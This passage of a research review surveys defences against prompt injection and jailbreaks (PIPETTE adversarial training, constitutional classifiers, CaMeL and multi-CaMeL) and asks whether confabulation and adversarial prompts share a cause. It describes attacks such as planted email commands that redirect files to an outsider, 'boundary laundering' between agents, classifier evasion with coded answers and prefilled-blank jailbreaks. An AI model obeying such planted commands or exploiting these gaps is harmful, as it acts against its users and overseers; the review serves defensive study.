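In three of the four cases, the larger collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack, but the test had only 40 tasks. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and that the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. The result is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help, but weak evidence that it usually makes agents easier to hijack.

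He et al. think the main reason is repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by reusing it. Both programs have checks meant to force variety, but these compare wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of rewordings of one trick may protect a model against that trick while leaving it open to others.

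Their own attack program, part of a system called PIPETTE, is rewarded for new tricks. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and software reduces the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. Another model then rates how fully the listed strategies explain a new injection, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

success × (1 − how fully known strategies explain the injection)

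where success is 1 or 0. A working injection that rates 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that rates 0.2 earns 0.8. The program found 8,299 working injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and training on them gave the lowest attack success rate in all four cases. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the rate was 20%. Large collections can therefore be useful if they are varied. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement, and that they haven't shown repetition to be the only cause.

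### Reasoning about the rules before acting

A model can also learn to reason about its rules before it responds. In 2024 Guan and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment, which applies this approach to jailbreaks by having the model reason about written safety policies. Safety training tends to affect only the first few tokens of a reply, and deliberative alignment may help with this because the model can assess a request before it starts to answer.

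He and colleagues adapted the idea to prompt injection. Before each action, their agent checks whether the latest material contains an instruction or an attempt to change the task, and whether every planned action serves the user's request. The agent may use information from the material to fulfil that request but can't take new requests from it.

They also reward individual tokens, because a single score for a whole task doesn't tell the model where it went wrong. During training, the developer knows which text is the injection. A program can therefore compare a token's probability when the model has been told to ignore that text with its probability when told to obey it:

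token score = ln(probability if told to ignore ÷ probability if told to obey)

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.06, the score is about 2.3, and training makes that token more likely in the same situation when there is no warning.

Adding these parts one at a time to Qwen3-4B showed what each contributed against one type of fixed attack:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack | Task completed without attack |
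|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Adversarial training only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from adversarial training. The checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's task, presumably because it could ignore the hostile sentence and still use the rest of the page. They changed the time per task only slightly, by between −0.5 and +0.6 seconds.

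### Screening what goes in and comes out

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads text and blocks whatever looks dangerous. It doesn't change what the main model has learned, so developers can update the classifier without retraining the main model. But it also blocks some harmless text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for screening both questions and answers. On a sample of real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers got past this design because it checked the question and the answer separately. An answer in coded language may look harmless without the question.

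A newer design replaced the separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that reads both together. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 test queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. The rate per query was about half as high, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The new classifier needed about 50% more compute to run.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues tried screening in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every conversation and passes the suspicious tenth or so to a better one. If the first classifier needs a third as much computation per conversation as the second, the total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the computation needed to run the second on everything. The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe that uses numbers the main model has already computed, and the whole system needs less than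 a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier.

On real traffic it flagged 0.05% of conversations, or about 500 in a million, compared with roughly 3,800 at the earlier rate. Some of those users may have had bad intentions, so the number of false refusals may be lower. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Specialists working outside the bounty programme had built such jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

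These low refusal rates are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow subject that few users ever raise. Prompt injection is harder to screen for, because an instruction on a web page may be legitimate. Many detectors also discard the whole page when they find something suspicious. The agent then lacks the information it needs, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work succeeds.

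### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Classifiers give little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone running a copy can leave the classifiers out. Users can also fine-tune away a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues did. This is the main reason for limiting what an open-weight model learns.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

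But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%. The new training raised the score by 57 points without the removal and by 48 with it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so removing material from the later training couldn't erase what K3 had already learned. Much of the remaining skill may also come from ordinary programming, since someone who can find and repair a flaw in a program often knows how to exploit it. Removing the ordinary programming material too would make the model a much worse programming assistant.

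Removal reduces the harm a successful jailbreak can do, but it doesn't make jailbreaks less likely to succeed. It also offers little protection against prompt injection, which exploits the model's ordinary ability to follow instructions.

### Designing for a model that will be fooled

Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99% of attacks still fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. He prefers designs that assume the model will be deceived. In a simple design he describes, a separate model reads each file and may reply only that it is relevant or not. A hostile file can still get itself wrongly included or excluded, but it can't pass on any commands.

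CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, allows more complicated work. Suppose a user asks an assistant to forward the file named in Priya's latest email to the accountant whose address she gives. Priya's email quotes a message from an outsider, who has hidden two commands in it. One is to forward the whole inbox, and the other is to replace the accountant's address with the outsider's. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

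1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program to open the email, extract a file name and an address, fetch the file, and send it to that address.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and supplies the file name and the address. The command to forward the inbox does nothing, because the plan has no such step and this model can't add one. However, the model may be fooled into supplying the outsider's address.
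3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. It marks the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the file, the software applies a policy. If the policy allows files to go only to known contacts, it stops at the outsider's address and asks the user.

The first two steps come from a design Willison proposed in 2023. That design alone would have sent the file to the outsider. CaMeL added the record of origins and the policy. The plan is fixed before any untrusted text arrives, as with a parameterised query.

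Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and a user who sees too many requests for approval may start to approve everything. CaMeL is also better at preventing harmful actions than biased text. If the user asks for a summary of a hotel's page, a command hidden in the page could still make the second model leave out the complaints, and the user would get a biased summary even though the plan ran as intended.

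### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that running CaMeL on each agent is not enough to protect them. In its example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A second agent fetches the records from a database, where an attacker has planted a command to email them to an outside address. The coordinator handles the records as untrusted data, but inserts the summary into its instructions to a third agent that sends messages. That agent treats the whole text as its user's request, so it adds a step to its plan and emails the records to the attacker.

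Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents is vulnerable to it if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass on results in their instructions. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The coordinator can tell the third agent to send the attached text to Julie, but that agent's planning model never sees the text.

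Researchers tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks, with 949 attacks on each model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0% even without protection, so the attacks were too weak to show whether either defence helped it. The researchers also switched off the policies in every version, so the results show whether an attacker can add steps to a plan, not whether the software stops a file from going to the wrong address.

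The drop in performance was clearest on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were smaller, at 13.4 points and about 0.9. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in the records can search elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allows for the gap.

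### The same attacks on different defences

Most developers test their defences on different models and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. He et al. ran several defences on Qwen3-4B with the same five types of fixed attack. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that screen incoming text. "Repeating the request" means placing the user's request again after the fetched text.

| Defence | Changes what the model learned? | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack | Task completed without attack |
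|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Repeating the request | No | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | No | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | No | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | No | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Yes | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The classifiers did no harm on clean pages, but under attack they stopped the agent from finishing many tasks that it would have completed with no defence. PIPETTE did best on every measure, but it is the researchers' own system, and Qwen3-4B is a very small model. Stronger models lose less from CaMeL's restrictions, so the gap between PIPETTE and CaMeL might be narrower for them.

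### Attackers who know the defence

A real attacker can revise an attack after each failure, as human testers do, and can also find out how a widely used product works. Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows the defence, because a defence that depends on secrecy will fail once somebody describes it online.

Fixed attacks can make a defence look much safer than it is. When He and colleagues tested SecOPD, another method of adversarial training, on Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks had an average success rate of 0.5%. A program that revised its injections up to 248 times per task succeeded on 30% of the tasks. For PIPETTE on the same model, the rate rose from 0.5% to 5%. The tests with the program again used the 40 vulnerable tasks, so some of the increase reflects the choice of tasks.

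On gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained to rank instructions, the same program succeeded on 92.5% of tasks before PIPETTE's training and 10% afterwards. A stronger or better-informed attacker may succeed more often. The attacking model kept trying, but it had only 4 billion parameters and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections fail against stronger attacks that adapt to their target. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable attacking agents could reliably mislead models that had seemed robust on public tests.

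A design like CaMeL is less exposed to such attackers, because better wording can't add a step once the plan is set. But its guarantee covers only the system its designers had in mind, and only if the software correctly tracks the origin of every value. The current software can miss untrusted data that affects a value indirectly, by determining which part of the program runs. Boundary laundering was also easy to overlook, since the fixed attacks exploited it in only 0.2% of cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues could build an attack around it because they knew how CaMeL separates instructions from data.

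## Whether the two failures have one cause

The remedies for confabulation have little in common with the defences against adversarial prompts. But if a single fault in training caused both failures, fixing that fault should help with both.

The usual argument for a single cause has four steps:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text plausibly.
2. A plausible continuation may be false, and it may obey someone who has no right to give orders.
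3. When the model lacks a fact, a plausible continuation contains an invented one.
4. When a prompt is hostile, a plausible continuation complies with it.

The first step is true of pretraining, but post-training rewards other things. In the TruthRL experiments, the same Llama model gave about twice as many wrong answers with one reward as with another, so the next-token objective alone can't determine how often a finished assistant fails. The second step is also true, though plausibility is somewhat related to truth and authority. Base models have a rough internal signal of which questions they can answer, and role labels have some effect inside a network even when the style of the text has more.

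The third step has the most support, because the singleton bound shows that a calibrated model must invent some rare facts. But which continuation is plausible depends on the setting. Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport when it completed a bare sentence about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, but declined to name one in a chat.

The fourth step is the weakest. A refusal can also be the plausible continuation. When a base model was made to begin its reply with an apology, it rarely went on to give a harmful answer. A base model given only the text of the hotel's web page might continue the page instead of following the command planted in it. Pretraining teaches a model that replies tend to follow requests, but post-training makes it an assistant that acts on them, and a planted command exploits that tendency.

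The argument therefore shows at most that the two failures share a contributing factor. A stronger claim is that one mechanism inside the network produces both. If that is true, changing the mechanism should change both failures, and models prone to one should be prone to the other.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

The best-known evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that computes one number and uses it to add something to the output of its layer. Even a small model has hundreds of thousands. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity shows that an answer is wrong:

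1. They asked a model general-knowledge questions from a set called TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining.
2. GPT-4o marked the words in each reply that contained the answer itself.
3. For those words, the researchers divided the size of each neuron's own output by the size of its layer's combined output. A neuron that adds 0.2 to a total of 10 has a contribution of 0.02.
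4. They trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that reduced most neurons' weights to zero. They named the neurons left with positive weights H-Neurons.

Between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000 were enough for the classifier to label answers as right or wrong. The table shows how often it labelled new answers correctly, with the result for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets. Half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

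| Model | TriviaQA | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

For five of the six models, the signal that the classifier learned from trivia carried over to questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifier did worse than chance on these questions.

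Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered four kinds of prompt. The first kind had a false premise, such as a question about cats' feathers. The second included a passage with false information, for instance about Marie Curie. In the third, the user objected to a correct answer, and in the fourth, the user made a harmful request inside a jailbreak template.

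Models generally went along with all four more often as the factor rose. Each unit added an average of about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Among the exceptions, Gemma-3-4B gave in to objecting users more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a readiness to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user seems to want one.

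Without retraining, the classifiers also separated right from wrong answers better than chance in all six corresponding base models. Instruction tuning had changed most of these neurons less than it changed the average neuron. Gao and colleagues therefore trace the neurons to next-token prediction. Their evidence shows that the signal exists before post-training, but not whether it comes from the objective or the training text, because both shaped the base models. They tested the base models only for wrong answers, so the link between these neurons and compliance may still come from post-training.

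More seriously, Gao and colleagues describe no comparison with random neurons for the scaling experiment, although they made one for detecting wrong answers. Tripling the activity of any few dozen neurons might disturb a model enough to change its behaviour.

### Repeating the experiment with controls

Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, supplied some of the missing controls by repeating the work on Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen's progress report *Week 2*, from March 2026, gives the change in compliance as the factor rises from 0 to 3:

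| Test | Change in compliance | 95% interval | Same scaling of random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage | +6.3 points | 4.2 to 8.5 | Almost no change (8 sets) |
| False premise | +4.8 points | 1.3 to 8.3 | Almost no change (3 sets) |
| Harmful request, reply cut at 256 tokens | +6.2 points | 2.4 to 10.0 | No control |
| Harmful request, full reply | +3.0 points | −1.2 to 7.2 | No control |

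The first two results are good evidence that these particular neurons matter, at least in this model. However, the whole change came from 138 of the 1,000 questions with a misleading passage. Gemma followed the passage at every factor on 600 of the others and at no factor on the remaining 262.

The jailbreak result shrank once Nguyen let Gemma finish its replies. Gao and colleagues had stopped each reply at 256 tokens before grading it. Gemma often began with a long ethical disclaimer and gave the harmful material afterwards, so a grader could mistake a shortened reply for a refusal. The disclaimers were longest when the neurons were switched off, so the cutoff hid more harmful material at that setting than at any other. With full replies, Gemma complied with 30.4% of the requests when the neurons were off and 33.4% when their activity was tripled, a difference that may be due to chance.

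Stronger activity may still have made the harmful replies worse. Nguyen reports that the share with highly actionable content rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. But the grading is unsettled. According to Nguyen's *Core story*, harmful replies become more frequent by 2.3 points per unit of scaling under one version of the grader, but by 0.5 points under another, with an interval that includes zero. The control for the second version used just one set of random neurons, and in April Nguyen's *Week 4* still listed the lack of paired controls as the jailbreak result's weakness.

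*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested the same kind of neuron on ordinary factual errors. It used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions from six fields, including law, finance and computer code. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers that used these neurons to detect errors averaged 0.78 in the field they were trained on and 0.56 in the others. Some did worse than chance, so neurons that signalled an error in one field signalled a correct answer in another. Switching the neurons off in three of the models changed the share of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Tripling the neurons' activity made as little difference.

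Their "hallucinations" include any wrong answer, even a misjudged moral question or a missed flaw in a program, and this broad definition probably weakens the transfer between fields. But the switching experiment also failed within each of the six fields, including general knowledge.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found a small effect. Switching off nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall may be unrelated to which neurons were chosen. They counted abstentions as wrong, so the model may have confabulated less and abstained more, but we can't tell from their published accuracy figures.

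They also question whether the neurons are special. When several neurons rise and fall together, the penalty in the classifier tends to keep one and discard the rest, more or less arbitrarily. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected had a close match among the neurons left out. *Week 2* describes a similar problem in Gemma's classifier, which still worked after a stronger penalty removed the neuron with the largest weight.

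Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found the same redundancy in four models answering medical questions. A few hundred randomly chosen neurons were as good at detecting wrong answers as the same number of carefully selected neurons. Across 16 combinations of model and question set, changing the selected neurons did not reliably reduce errors more than changing random ones.

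The neurons therefore help to predict when a model will answer an ordinary question wrongly, but changing them hardly affects how often it does. In one small model, tested with good controls, changing them did affect how readily it accepted a false premise or a misleading passage. The two failures overlap most clearly on questions like the one about cats' feathers, where a model that accepts the premise also has to invent the details. The evidence that the neurons affect jailbreaks is much weaker, and none of these studies tested prompt injection.

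Even a comparison with random neurons doesn't establish what an intervention does. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) describes an intervention that made a model confabulate. On questions about familiar names, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to zero. The intervention also affected refusals far more than changes to random features did, so that comparison alone could have suggested that the model had become better at judging when to abstain.

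### One pattern of optimisation

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, make a mathematical case for a shared cause. They treat each failure as something an attacker could bring about by adjusting the input to lower a loss. For jailbreaks, the loss is

−ln p(harmful reply | input)

which falls as the chosen reply becomes more probable. For confabulation, they use a loss based on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. For each output token it is

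−ln Aₜ + λ × Σ ln Aⱼ

where Aₜ is the attention on one chosen position in the input, the Aⱼ are the attention on all the others, and λ sets how much the others matter. Lowering this loss concentrates attention on the chosen position. Nothing in it depends on whether the output is true. If the chosen position holds the word that matters most to the question, lowering the loss might even improve the answer.

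Jin and colleagues then offer two propositions. The first is that the two losses approach the same value as the model's attention and its output scores concentrate on their targets, which requires λ to approach zero. The second is that the two losses push the input in similar directions, which requires λ to be large. No single value of λ satisfies both conditions.

The proof of the first proposition also assumes the equality it is meant to establish, because it sets the difference between the two losses to zero and works out what relationship this requires. The equality fails in simple cases. For example, the proposition's limit allows a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in which the target token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of zero. The target's probability is then only about 41%, so the jailbreak loss for that token is about 0.90, while the other loss is 0 if all the attention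 is on the chosen position and λ is zero.

The second proposition relies on a term that appears in both gradients, which give the directions in which the input should change. This term describes how the input affects the output through attention. The gradient of a loss designed to make the model answer correctly would contain a similar term, because the input would also affect that loss through attention.

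The experiments used 50 prompts and two vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The researchers switched off the images for this part. Both losses fell over 80 steps of optimisation, but optimisation is meant to lower any loss. Their gradients had a similarity score above 0.93, where 1 means identical directions. Without an unrelated loss for comparison, we cannot tell whether that similarity is unusual.

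In their tests of defences, a remedy for one failure did help with the other. OPERA and VCD change how a model generates text so that it relies more on the image. Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static are instructions for the model to check a request for danger. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 on questions about images, many of them visual illusions, and against FigStep, a jailbreak that presents the harmful request as text inside an image.

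| Method | Designed to reduce | Questions answered correctly | FigStep attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Errors about images | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| VCD | Errors about images | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

A shared cause would explain this pattern, but so would simpler features of the methods. AdaShield-Static includes an instruction to examine the image carefully, and Goal Prioritization has the model write out its thoughts before answering. Either could help with a visual illusion. The questions also test whether a model sees an image correctly, so a wrong answer is closer to misreading than to inventing a missing fact. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the defended models refused harmless requests, so some of the resistance to FigStep may come from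 general caution. A similar test on a current text model, with obscure facts in place of illusions, would be much stronger evidence.

### Confabulations made on purpose

Jin and colleagues took their 50 prompts from a 2023 paper by Yao, Ning and colleagues, *LLM Lies*, which describes confabulations as a form of adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a neural network give a wrong output. Yao and colleagues used a program to replace tokens in a prompt until the model produced a false statement they had chosen in advance, such as the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election. Some of the prompts this produced looked like nonsense.

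This shows that the search methods behind machine-optimised jailbreaks can also produce falsehoods, which is unsurprising because the attacker can choose any target sentence, whether false, harmful or odd. The finding doesn't show that everyday confabulations have the same cause. Someone who asks DeepSeek for Adam Kalai's birthday has not altered the prompt to produce a wrong date. A model that names the wrong election winner only when its prompt is scrambled has probably learned the right answer, so its error is not a confabulation.

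Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) approaches the question by studying character traits. The researchers studied three main traits, which they called "evil", "sycophancy" and "hallucination", in two small open-weight models. For each trait, they gave a model opposite instructions, such as to make up facts and to admit ignorance, and averaged its internal activity under each. The difference between the two averages is a direction inside the network. Adding that direction to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

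They also found that fine-tuning data designed to bring out one trait often strengthened others. This gives some support to the common-cause theory and fits the idea that a model infers a whole character from a few examples of its behaviour. But the researchers could extract a separate direction for each trait, which suggests that the traits are related but not identical. None of the three traits is the same as following a hostile prompt. Sycophancy, for example, involves agreeing with the user, but a model that follows a command on a web page acts against the user.

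### The same failures without text prediction

Adversarial examples are older than today's language models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an image classifier that labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed each pixel by an amount too small for a person to see, the classifier labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It had learned from labelled images, not from predicting text.

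Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a classifier gives each number in an image a weight w and adds up the results to get its score for "gibbon". An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by ε in whichever direction raises the score, for a total increase of

ε × Σ |w|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

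Machine-optimised strings are the closest equivalent in text, since a program finds them in much the same way. They therefore probably work because of a general weakness in neural networks, not because of next-token prediction. This explanation doesn't cover an ordinary sentence on a hotel's web page, which works as an adversarial prompt because the model understands it. Adversarial prompts may have more than one cause, which makes them less likely to share a single cause with confabulation.

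Image classifiers also show something like confabulation. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated pictures that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a classifier confidently identified as familiar objects. The classifier had no way to abstain from choosing a label. A defender of a common cause could reply that both failures occur because neural networks give confident outputs for inputs unlike their training data. That may be right, but it no longer attributes the failures to the next-token objective. It also doesn't fit made-up birthdays well, because a question about a stranger's birthday looks just like thousands of others in the training text.

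Healthy people confabulate too, not only patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, volunteers chose the more attractive of two faces, and a researcher used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. People also fall for fraudulent emails that appear to come from their manager. So neither failure requires next-token training, but this is only weak evidence about language models, because different causes can produce similar behaviour in brains and machines.

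Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes the two failures by intent and by what triggers them. An attacker sets out to cause a jailbreak, while a confabulation needs no attacker. Yet the survey's background section also calls jailbreaking "a structural hallucination", because it describes jailbreaking as the generation of "incorrect or inappropriate outputs" and then applies an argument that incorrect outputs are inevitable. That definition is so broad that every error counts as both failures, which is the only reason they have a common cause under it. A jailbreak can succeed without any confabulation, for example when a model gives an accurate recipe for a poison.

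### Attacks on diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing word by word, can also be jailbroken. This is evidence against word-by-word generation as the common cause, because models that write in another way should then be safer. In *The Devil behind the mask* (2025), Wen, Qu and colleagues gave such models a harmful request together with a partly written reply that had blanks in it. The models often filled the blanks with harmful content. The success rate on Dream reached 100% by one measure, but that measure counts any reply without the usual refusal phrases as a success.

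The attack is like writing the first words of an ordinary model's reply, except that the attacker can fix words anywhere in the reply. A model trained to make the whole passage coherent is unlikely to refuse, because a refusal would not fit with those words. Jailbreaks therefore don't depend on left-to-right generation, and the calibration theorem shows that confabulation doesn't either.

These attacks can't rule out the broader training objective, matching the distribution of human text, as a cause. Masked diffusion models are trained on that objective too, since they learn by predicting missing pieces of human text. A better test would use a capable language model that had never been trained this way, but none exists. Even models that learn mostly from rewards start as text predictors.

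### Whether the same models fail at both

If one mechanism caused both failures, models that often confabulate should also be easy to attack. OpenAI's 2025 models fit this prediction. o4-mini gave far more wrong answers on SimpleQA than the later GPT-5-mini, and attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded more often on o4-mini than on the three GPT-5 models tested. But developers work on both problems at once, so newer models will tend to improve on both even if the causes are unrelated.

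GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the idea of a single cause. It seldom abstained in Artificial Analysis's test when it lacked the answer, yet no injection attack in the test of multi-CaMeL succeeded against it, even without protection. Those attacks were weak, so GPT-5.5 may be less robust than the result suggests. Still, its strong tendency to guess did not make it obey simple planted commands.

One model can't establish a pattern, and the published rankings are hard to combine because OpenAI's GPT-Red results cover its own models, while Artificial Analysis compares models from many companies at several reasoning settings. A correlation between confabulation and vulnerability to adversarial prompts would also be difficult to interpret, because larger models and models from better-funded developers may do well on both tests for separate reasons.

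Researchers could avoid these difficulties by taking one base model, training some copies to abstain when they lack an answer and others to ignore planted commands, and then testing every copy on both failures. If the failures share a mechanism, each kind of training should also reduce the other failure, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. TruthRL and PIPETTE each provide half of the method, but nobody seems to have published the combined test.
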